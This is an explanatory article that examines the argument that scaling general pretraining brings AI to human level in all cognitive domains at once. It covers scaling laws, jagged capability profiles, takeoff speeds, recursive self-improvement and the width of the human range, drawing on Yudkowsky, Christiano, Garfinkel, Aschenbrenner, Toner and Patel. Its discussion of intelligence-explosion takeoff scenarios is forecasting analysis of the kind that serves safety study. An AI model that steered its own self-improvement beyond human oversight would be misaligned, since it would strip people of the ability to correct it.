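# The argument that general pretraining brings AI to human level in all cognitive domains at once

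## Pretraining, human level and takeoff explained

According to the argument that general pretraining brings AI to human level in all cognitive domains at once, a single system will go from below ordinary people to above the best experts in most kinds of mental work within the same short period. The reasoning is that developers now train one system on a huge and varied body of text, and its abilities improve together as they scale up the training. Machines might instead match people one skill at a time, with translation in one decade, medical diagnosis in the next, and running a company long after that. People who expect AI to quickly surpass human ability often rely on some part of the pretraining argument, though no single author sets out all of it.

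### Systems for one task and general learners

For most of AI's history, each new task required a new system. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its engineers first trained a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) to imitate moves from records of strong human games. They then had it play against itself and adjusted the weights according to whether it won or lost. During a match, the program combined the network's estimates with a search through possible continuations. The system was built specifically for Go. Its input was a position on a 19 by 19 board, and its output was a move and an estimate of who would win, so it could not play draughts or read a contract.

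OpenAI's GPT models continue text, so a person can give them any task that can be written as text to continue. GPT-3, released in 2020 with roughly a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, could translate a sentence, add two numbers or answer a trivia question after seeing a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks. It did many such tasks badly. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects very capable AI to arrive suddenly, saw a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" in GPT-3. Yudkowsky considered it less deep than a chimpanzee but usable on a wide range of problems.

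A system of this sort is a general learner. With specialised systems, the year in which machines overtake people at a task depends on when somebody decides to work on it and how hard it proves, so nobody would expect machines to overtake people at Go and tax law in the same year. With a general learner, the dates are linked, because a larger training run can change its performance at everything it does. Researchers disagree about how closely they are linked.

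### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining means training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of modern AI's techniques for particular abilities harness the product of this one much simpler process.

Greene (2026) describes the steps of pretraining in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model starts with random weights. It receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts each weight slightly to make the true text more probable. It repeats this over a vast amount of text.

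The measure of error is the loss, the average surprise per token:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t* | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of the text.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of one quarter after "I really like", that token adds 1.39 to the summed loss. It would add 0.69 at a probability of one half, and nothing at certainty. Perplexity, which is often used in place of loss, is *e* raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.9 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. The formula has no separate terms for subjects such as chemistry or chess. Case law and recipes go into the same average, which training lowers.

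A freshly pretrained model continues text, which isn't always useful. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, as a web page might. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes the usual recipe. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

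The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering, improved most in mathematics, coding and science. This may be partly because automatic checks are easier to write for sums and software than for diplomacy. The uneven improvement is a first reason to doubt that all domains must rise together, and it comes from post-training rather than pretraining.

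Current frontier models are trained in both stages. Anthropic (2026) says that its models Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all from September and October 2026, were each pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then given substantial post-training. The proportions differ between developers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model whose developers spent most of their time on the computing cluster on pretraining. This left time only for light fine-tuning and a short run of reinforcement learning, so they called the result a preview.

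The argument credits pretraining, so it matters how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. Comparisons between models suggest that post-training contributes substantially. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so two models can have the same loss and differ widely in what they can do. The Japanese news page oaoage tabulates the comparison in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. The later o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, but scores only 137.

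Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that from 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5. Since then pretraining has picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's published losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The losses come from a single test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

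Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough split between the contributions of pretraining and post-training in models whose weights are public. With the quality of the pretrained model held constant, capability still rose about half as fast as the overall trend among the best of these models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If something like it does, "general pretraining" in the argument has to mean pretraining plus a great deal of later work. That is a problem for the argument if post-training builds new skills one domain at a time, wherever somebody has written a grader, but not if it mostly brings out skills the model already learned in pretraining.

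### Effective compute and scaling laws

Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. Raw compute is a poor way to compare runs from different years because methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying raw compute by the gain in efficiency. If a company in 2026 needs 10^25 operations to reach a loss that required 10^26 with the methods of 2023, its effective compute in 2023 terms is 10^26. A company that uses four times as many operations and finds methods three times as efficient raises its effective compute twelvefold.

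A scaling law is an observed relationship between the size of a training run and the resulting loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose plots the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, found that loss falls as a power law in compute, the amount of data and the number of weights. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, so researchers can forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones.

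A model's loss does not show when it will be able to write a sound contract. In a comment on OpenAI's chart of losses, which Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The argument that AI will reach human level in all domains at once needs this missing link between a falling average loss and skill in each domain. Effective compute, as a measure of progress, leaves out whatever post-training adds if efficiency is measured by loss. OpenAI's chart also plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training operations, which would help to show how much of the recent drop comes from bigger training runs and how much from better ones.

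### Human level at what, and compared with whom

"Human level" sounds like one mark on a ruler. At least four different bars go by that name:

- **Average adult:** the median person, with no training in the task.
- **Skilled generalist:** an able, educated person who can pick the task up with some instruction and a reference book.
- **Domain expert:** somebody who does the task for a living.
- **Best in the world:** the record holder, or the few people at the very top of a field.

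The gap between average and expert human performance varies enormously from task to task. Most adults can read a bus timetable about as well as anyone, but most cannot translate Finnish into Korean at all. A program that translates a few sentences correctly has therefore passed the average adult, though it may still be far worse than a professional. A claim that AI has reached human level "in translation" means very little without saying which humans it is being compared with.

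The meaning of "domain" is just as unclear. In medicine, a domain might be a test, such as the licensing exam, a skill, such as diagnosing a disease from a written case, or the whole occupation, which includes examining a frightened patient, noticing what the patient leaves out and making decisions from incomplete records. A model can pass the exam years before it could do the job, because the exam covers only what examiners can write down and mark.

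Anthropic's assessments show how far apart the human bars can be within one field. The company works on the assumption that a person with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon could get substantial help from Sonnet 5.5. The same model struggled on longer, open-ended research tasks, which limits how far it could replace an expert. Haiku 5.5 beat the larger Claude Opus 5 on part of a test of predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but then had trouble using such predictions to design new sequences. For AI research, Anthropic's higher threshold is the work of large teams of top researchers, which is above all four human bars.

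Researchers call a profile like this jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that seem no harder to people. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the same unevenness across the industry, with systems that excelled in complex settings but failed at counting objects. Whether AI reaches human level in every domain at once therefore depends on which human level is meant. Domains might reach the level of an average adult within a year or two of one another and the level of the world's best decades apart, or the reverse.

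### Fast and continuous takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Most writers think feedback would drive it, as AI helps to build better AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which a coding model does perhaps 1% of the work of creating the next AI, later systems do 5% or 50%, and eventually a system does all of it, much faster than people could.

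A fast takeoff is a short one. Alexander's essay reports that Yudkowsky's early estimate ranged from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. A continuous takeoff is one without jumps, in which each system improves modestly on the one before. Duration and smoothness are separate properties, so a takeoff can be both fast and continuous, though writers often contrast the two. Alexander's example is an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its growth from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of growth is the same in both years.

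Paul Christiano, the researcher who has done most to defend the continuous view, gives it a testable form. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects the world economy to double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A doubling now takes about 25 years, so this "slow takeoff", as he calls it, is slow only compared with a fast one. According to Alexander, Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

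Both camps care whether AI reaches human level in all domains together because the answer affects how much warning people get. Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before very powerful AI exists, and he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. That is easy to picture if domains reach human level at different times. If AI overtakes people at bookkeeping and programming years before science or strategy, governments see the change coming, researchers can study systems that are still weaker than people in the ways that matter most, and institutions adapt to one shock before the next. If every domain reaches human level within the same few months, there is little chance to do any of this, and safety methods have to be ready in advance. But domains could also reach human level together over twenty years, with plenty of notice. And staggered progress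 gives little warning if nobody uses the early systems. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky grants that self-driving cars might become practical a few years before the end, but replies that regulators would take longer than that to allow them on the road.

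## The argument premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument that AI will reach human level in all domains at once has five premises:

1. One common ability governs how well a system does in most domains.
2. Scaling up pretraining raises that common ability.
3. Skill in each domain follows without separate work on it, either because the training data contain material from the domain (coverage) or because training on other subjects improves it too (transfer).
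4. The human thresholds of different domains lie close together. A domain's human threshold is the amount of common ability at which a model reaches a given human level there, such as that of an untrained adult.
5. The human range is narrow. In each domain, the distance from a weak performer to the best person alive is small compared with the distance AI covers in a few years.

"At once" covers the claim that AI enters the human range in most domains at about the same time and the claim that it passes the best people soon after. The first follows if the premises about common ability, pretraining, coverage or transfer, and close thresholds all hold. The second follows if the human range is also narrow. Either claim could be true without the other. AI might enter the human range in every domain in the same year but take decades to pass the best people. Or it might go from novice to world champion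 within a month in each domain it masters, but master those domains decades apart.

If there were no common ability, a larger training run could make a model better at chemistry but not at negotiating. Without coverage or transfer, developers would need a separate project for each domain, as they did in AlphaGo's time. The premise about thresholds is easier to overlook, but the argument also fails without it, as some arithmetic shows.

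### Why a common ability is not enough

Suppose that a system's ability in domain *i* is

A_i = λ_i·G + S_i

Here G is the common ability, and the weight λ_i is the number of points the domain gains when G rises by one. S_i is whatever is specific to the domain. It is positive if developers have, say, run reinforcement learning with a grader for that domain, and negative if the training data contain little about it. Human performance runs from L_i, the bottom of the human range, to H_i, the top. AI enters the range when A_i reaches L_i and leaves it when A_i passes H_i, so

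G at entry = (L_i − S_i) / λ_i

G at exit = (H_i − S_i) / λ_i

If G rises by *g* points a year, the crossing time is (H_i − L_i) / (λ_i·*g*) years.

An invented example has three domains, called bookkeeping, law and diplomacy. Every weight is 1 and every domain-specific part is 0, so AI has the same score in all three, and the scores are perfectly correlated as they rise. G starts at 100 and increases by 10 a year.

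| Domain | Human range | AI enters | AI passes the top | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 100–105 | year 0 | year 0.5 | 0.5 years |
| Law | 110–150 | year 1 | year 5 | 4 years |
| Diplomacy | 160–165 | year 6 | year 6.5 | 0.5 years |

After five and a half years, G is 155. AI is then better than the best bookkeeper and the best lawyer but worse than the weakest diplomat, so its profile is jagged even though it has only one ability. AI takes just six months to cross the human range in each of bookkeeping and diplomacy, but it enters the range for diplomacy six years later than the range for bookkeeping.

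A common ability alone therefore does not bring AI to human level in every domain at once. Faster growth in G brings forward the date for each domain, but the level of G required depends on how good people are at that domain as well as on AI. Evolution, schooling and practice have made people much better at some things than at others, and nothing in the training of a language model makes it reach those different levels at the same time. Even a near-perfect correlation between AI's scores in different domains would not show whether it reaches human level in them together.

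The other terms can make the dates earlier or later. Fifty points of special training in diplomacy would move AI's entry there from year 6 to year 1. If law had a weight of 2 and a domain-specific part of −100, AI would still start at 100 in law but would gain 20 points a year. It would then enter after six months and cross in two years instead of four.

Faster growth in G would shorten the time between domains. If G rose by 100 points a year, AI would enter bookkeeping immediately, law after about five weeks and diplomacy after seven months, even though the entry thresholds for bookkeeping and diplomacy lie 60 points apart. It would be past the best people in all three within eight months. So one can argue that domains reach human level together either because their thresholds lie close together or because the common ability will grow so fast that the distance hardly matters.

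### Growth through feedback

The older writing is mostly about growth in machine intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition covers every domain, though the explosion requires only the ability to design machines.

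In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's idea into a question about returns, meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He illustrates the stakes with a nuclear pile, in which the crucial number, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first pile, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the output of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Output rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

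Yudkowsky's case for high returns draws on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder for evolution to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could add hardware and rewrite its own software. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, objects in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that evolution was not selecting for the activities at which people now excel, so their sudden success may be a poor guide to how quickly a process aimed at those activities would improve. This dispute is about how fast G grows and does not involve training on broad data.

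The premise that the human range is narrow goes back to *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), which put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of all possible minds. Nick Bostrom took up both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He also considered an AI that reaches human level first and then gains a great deal by reading what people have written. OpenAI developed the GPT models in the opposite order, starting by training them on human writing.

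Only part of the pretraining version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky, namely the narrow range and the feedback. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he called GPT-3's generality shallow in 2021. He did not think that predicting text had given GPT-3 the kind of general intelligence his argument was about.

### One algorithm, and Garfinkel's objection to sudden emergence

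The premise of a common ability is related to the older "one algorithm" argument, which AI Impacts describes and disputes. According to this argument, if intelligence, or something close to it, is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in a few steps, perhaps one, and each step would bring enormous progress because intelligence is so valuable. AI Impacts lists three reasons people give for thinking it is simple. The first is that evolution found it fairly quickly. The second is that the mental moves needed for Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, once a system can also navigate many different contexts. The third is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the algorithm and need only hardware and adjustment.

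Anyone who believes that deep learning is the algorithm for intelligence is close to believing that scaling pretraining raises one common ability. But there is then much less reason to expect a sudden jump, because the remaining task is to gather enough hardware, and AI Impacts notes that people would usually expect steady progress from that. AI Impacts answers the rest of the argument with the track record of inventions. People have invented many simple things, but inventions rarely put a technology more than about ten years ahead of its trend. To persuade AI Impacts, someone would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

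This reply is about jumps, and a common ability could exist without them. The weak point here is that one algorithm can produce many separate abilities. DeepMind used the same procedure to train AlphaZero on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Pretraining puts every subject into one set of weights, which makes a shared ability possible but does not guarantee it.

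*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that people had tended to discuss as one. The first is sudden emergence, a term that the wiki entry *Sudden emergence* credits to Garfinkel and describes as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. The second is an "explosive aftermath", a rapid rise in capability once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, exists. Garfinkel objected that people assumed the two hypotheses were either both true or both false. He considered sudden emergence the less likely and thought that a gradual arrival could leave ample time to deal with the risks. His interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, examines the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single system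 with human breadth appears while other AI is still narrow.

Sudden emergence is also different from reaching human level in all domains together. If G rose by only one point a year and all the human thresholds lay within two points of one another, AI would reach human level in every domain within two years of the first, without any jump. An overnight jump from 90 to 170 would carry AI past the best bookkeepers, lawyers and diplomats in the example, even though the thresholds there are far apart. People who pictured a brain in a box therefore did not have to argue that the thresholds lie close together. That premise is missing from the argument, and people who expect ability to rise steadily through scaling need it, unless they expect the rise to be very fast. They seem to have inherited their conclusion from the brain-in-a-box picture, where the premise was unnecessary.

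### Aschenbrenner's school ages

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known illustration of the pretraining version in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The chart plots effective compute against time and marks levels of human development on the right-hand side. It places GPT-2 (2019) level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with a primary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) with a smart high-school student. The line then continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer, with a question mark.

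Training compute had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much growth again. Extrapolating from these rates, Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and so expected a second improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The chart counts only the effect of scaling on pretrained models, before any post-training, so it directly illustrates the premise that scaling pretraining raises a common ability.

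He did see the limited supply of text as a threat to that premise. Meta's open model Llama 3 had already trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, has only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can repeat text, but after about 16 passes, more repetition adds almost nothing. OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen faster since February 2026 than before, so the shortage has not stopped progress yet.

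One reason may be that developers have learned to prepare data better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study he ran with Princeton student Jerry Han on public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than architecture did, mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. That work requires no expertise outside machine learning. This somewhat supports the premise that skill follows without a separate project for each domain.

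The school ages are harder to defend. Aschenbrenner himself calls the comparison with human intelligence difficult and flawed, and he bases each label on what impressed people at the time. For GPT-2, which he labels a preschooler, this included a passable paragraph about the American Civil War, the best of ten attempts, though the model could barely count to five. These abilities do not match a preschooler's, since preschoolers do not write about the Civil War and many can count to five. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed equating GPT-4 with a bright high-school student as the first "leap of faith" in his argument.

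Aschenbrenner admits that GPT-4 was uneven too. It was much better than smart high-school students at some tasks and could not do others at all. He attributes most of the gaps to "hobbling", meaning fixable handicaps such as having no tools or no chance to reason step by step. In his view, most of the raw intelligence is already there, and better post-training and software will release it.

That may be right, but almost any weakness could be called a hobble, so it is fairer to test Aschenbrenner's explanation by what removes the weakness. The explanation gains support if a general remedy, such as letting models reason at length, improves many domains that nobody has worked on, and loses support if each domain improves only once it has its own grader.

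### The missing premise about thresholds

A single column of school ages makes sense only if the human thresholds are close together. Otherwise a model with a given amount of common ability would be at a high-school level in one subject and a preschool level in another. Aschenbrenner's chart relies on this assumption, but he doesn't state it as a premise or argue for it. The "one algorithm" argument also leaves it implicit.

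A defender of the argument could treat general reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. Every domain that depends on such reasoning would then have the same threshold, and AI would reach human level in all the sciences together. Aschenbrenner's own examples fit this poorly, since GPT-3 could write rudimentary code and GPT-4 could write complicated programs, so the skill came in degrees. The defender can reply that neither model had general reasoning yet, but that is hard to check until somebody says how to recognise it.

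AI Impacts gives a reason to expect thresholds to differ. A job requires many abilities, and a machine can replace a person only when its weakest relevant ability is good enough. By then it should far exceed people in some of the others. Self-driving cars, for instance, may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances. AI Impacts also doubts that "competing with humans" is a threshold at all, because people differ in skill and the gap between person and machine varies by task. It would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow in some ability that matters for almost everything.

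The point about weakest abilities can also support simultaneity. Suppose the same missing ability, such as learning from experience over months of work, keeps AI from doing many jobs. Once AI gained that ability, it could become fit for all of them at about the same time, even if it had gained the other abilities they require years apart. But this depends on one ability being the last obstacle in most jobs, and in manual work or work that depends on personal trust the last obstacle is probably something else.

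Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks the gaps may persist. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she calls Aschenbrenner's chart the epitome of the view that jaggedness will go away. Her first example of jaggedness is models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether the lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

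Toner expects the unevenness to last partly because there is no automatic way to grade work such as business strategy or event planning. Some work also depends on information that is hard to give a model as text. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, while Toner's colleague who manages grants has to use several clumsy university portals, deal with outdated guidance and know whom to ask for an exception. Other work has to withstand hackers or a military enemy, so a system must perform better before anyone can rely on it. And some work that looks purely mental depends on physical experience, as when a senior scientist draws on forty years of tinkering to advise on a laboratory set-up.

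Toner herself says that all this is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run. She disagrees with Aschenbrenner about the order in which abilities will arrive and the time between them. Better graders and software that gathers context for the model could narrow some of the gaps she describes. Greater common ability might not narrow a gap caused by lack of access to a laboratory.

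### Patel's route through AI research

If the growth in G speeds up enough, those gaps might last only months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he came to expect something similar. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

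Progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each.

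In his reply to critics, Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, able to solve a Millennium Prize problem but not to edit his videos, and he considers current AI worse than people at almost everything. He does not infer from its skill at mathematics that it must be nearly as good in other fields. Instead, he expects progress in those fields to come through AI research. AI is best at well-defined problems with answers it can check, and much of AI research consists of such problems, since a laboratory can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. Once AI does this research as well as the best people, he expects it to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

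He expects this progress to be general because earlier methods also worked on tasks they weren't developed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, to improve translation, but it proved just as good at predicting other text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and the same models are now useful in many other domains.

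Patel argues that G will grow very fast, so he does not need the thresholds to lie close together. He also does not rely on pretraining alone, because automated researchers could improve any part of the process. He does rely heavily on a common ability, because the improvements that AI finds by working on measurable problems have to raise its ability in fields where nobody has a good measure. Toner had described this reasoning a year earlier as the expectation that once AI can automate its own research, it will fix its own weaknesses.

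Patel's best evidence supports the part of his argument about research speed. He cites the independent evaluator METR, which found after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI's help. This finding is much weaker evidence about work that is not well defined.

Cindy Wu objects that most of the effort of building AGI goes into turning fuzzy concepts into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that general measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game test is the most relevant to whether AI reaches human level in all domains at once, because it measures how fast a system learns in a domain that its training did not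 cover. But doing well on it would not show that the system could soon run a negotiation.

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of the acceleration but rejects the conclusion. He expects that models will become superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years and that this will make experiments far easier, but not that it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, G might grow faster for a time without AI ever gaining the abilities it lacks in the neglected domains.

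Forecasters who take an intelligence explosion seriously also differ over timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast that Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that before 2029 such an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

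## The premise that the human range is narrow

If the human range is narrow, AI will pass the best people soon after it catches up with ordinary ones. The best-known case for a narrow range is a diagram in *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky wrote that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they only deal with minds in that range in everyday life. He drew a longer line that continues far to the right of Einstein. The mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left-hand end, with the last two almost touching.

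Yudkowsky argues that the human range is narrow because human brains share one design. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks, but a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky also recalls showing the diagram at a conference in 2006, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that part of the line for things like a brain the size of a planet. He thinks people are badly equipped for science, because their brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and they need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. This is a reason to think machines could go far beyond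 Einstein, but it doesn't settle how long they would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

### Design, performance and effort

The diagram has no units, and people have interpreted its distances in three ways. Distance in design is how much two brains differ in anatomy or genes. Distance in performance is how much better one person does at a task than another. Distance in effort is how much more research, data and computing power developers need to take a machine from one level to the other.

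Two systems can have the same design but differ greatly in performance, and the effort needed to get from one to the other can be small or large. Suppose two computers run the same chess program, but one is a thousand times faster. The faster one plays far better. Matching it requires only buying a faster computer, which might cost very little or more than anyone can pay.

The time AI takes to cross the human range is the effort required divided by the effort developers put in each year. Yudkowsky's point about the cerebellum concerns design rather than effort. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts distinguishes performance from development effort, and notes that people who accept the diagram's narrow range of performance sometimes infer that crossing it must also take little effort.

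### Rocket cars and harmful mutations

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why that inference fails. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might notice the similarity and conclude that their own car, once it reaches two miles an hour, will soon be as fast as the best of them. But the slow cars are slow because something has broken, such as a fuel tank. Repairing one takes an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it, whereas the builder still has about two centuries of engineering to do.

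People may differ in intelligence because some carry more harmful mutations than others. Each generation acquires new mutations that harm the brain, and natural selection gradually removes them, until the two processes balance. The range of human intelligence would then depend on how often mutations occur, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection favours intelligence, not on how hard it is to design a better brain. The similar anatomy of a village idiot and Einstein therefore doesn't show how quickly engineers could get from one level to the other.

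Grace uses dead people as an extreme example. A dead brain can closely resemble a living one, but when AI passed the level of a dead human, that did not mean it was about to pass living humans. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important feature of a living one. Grace agreed and said her point was that brains can be similar in structure but differ in what matters.

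The mutation argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. Grace also allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. AI Impacts adds that other discoveries about people could be informative. For example, if people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that making a machine bigger makes it much smarter.

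The same reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better examples of a design they already had. She doubted it, because developers working hard on AI would be unlikely to leave it with an easily fixed fault. The history of pretraining weakens this reply. GPT-3 was essentially a much larger GPT-2, so GPT-2's small size was something like an easily fixed fault. OpenAI needed few new ideas to fix it, though it did need much more computing power. Whether that makes the human range narrow depends on how much computing power it takes to cross, which can't be determined from anatomy.

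### How much people differ

AI Impacts believes that the range of human performance is wide compared with the range below it. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Nearly everyone in both groups was probably above average in the field. But AI Impacts does not know how much of these gaps comes from general ability and how much from training, motivation or a mixture of unrelated skills.

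The psychologist David Wechsler reached a very different figure in 1935. He compared roughly the best and the worst person in every thousand on capacities that have a scale with a true zero, including physical ones such as running. The best were often only two to three times as good as the worst. People who side with Yudkowsky cite this as evidence that the human range is narrow.

Wechsler's and Shockley's findings can both be right, because Wechsler measured something closer to the separate abilities, while Shockley counted finished work, where small advantages multiply. Suppose a research paper requires four abilities, and output is proportional to each. Somebody who is twice as good as a colleague at all four will produce sixteen times as much.

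Many scales of ability don't support ratios. A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of about 800 and a world champion about 2,800, but the champion is not three and a half times as good, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Each gap of 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a gap of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to one. The same difference in skill looks modest as a ratio of ratings and enormous as odds.

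A psychology experiment from the 1960s comes closer to putting people and animals on one scale. Subjects had to learn to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best people 138. The children were almost as far from the best people as from the monkeys, which fits Hofstadter's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But this is a single old experiment, and its weakest human subjects were small children.

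None of these measurements shows how much effort a developer would need to cross the human range. Loss falls slowly under the scaling laws, so closing even a twofold gap in performance could take a lot more compute. How long machines have actually taken to cross the range is more direct evidence.

### How long specialised systems took

In 2020 AI Impacts dated the crossing of the human range in five tasks.

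| Task | AI reaches the bottom | AI reaches the top | Crossing time | Human at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | highest-rated player |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | world champion |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years | strong professional |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | a practised volunteer |

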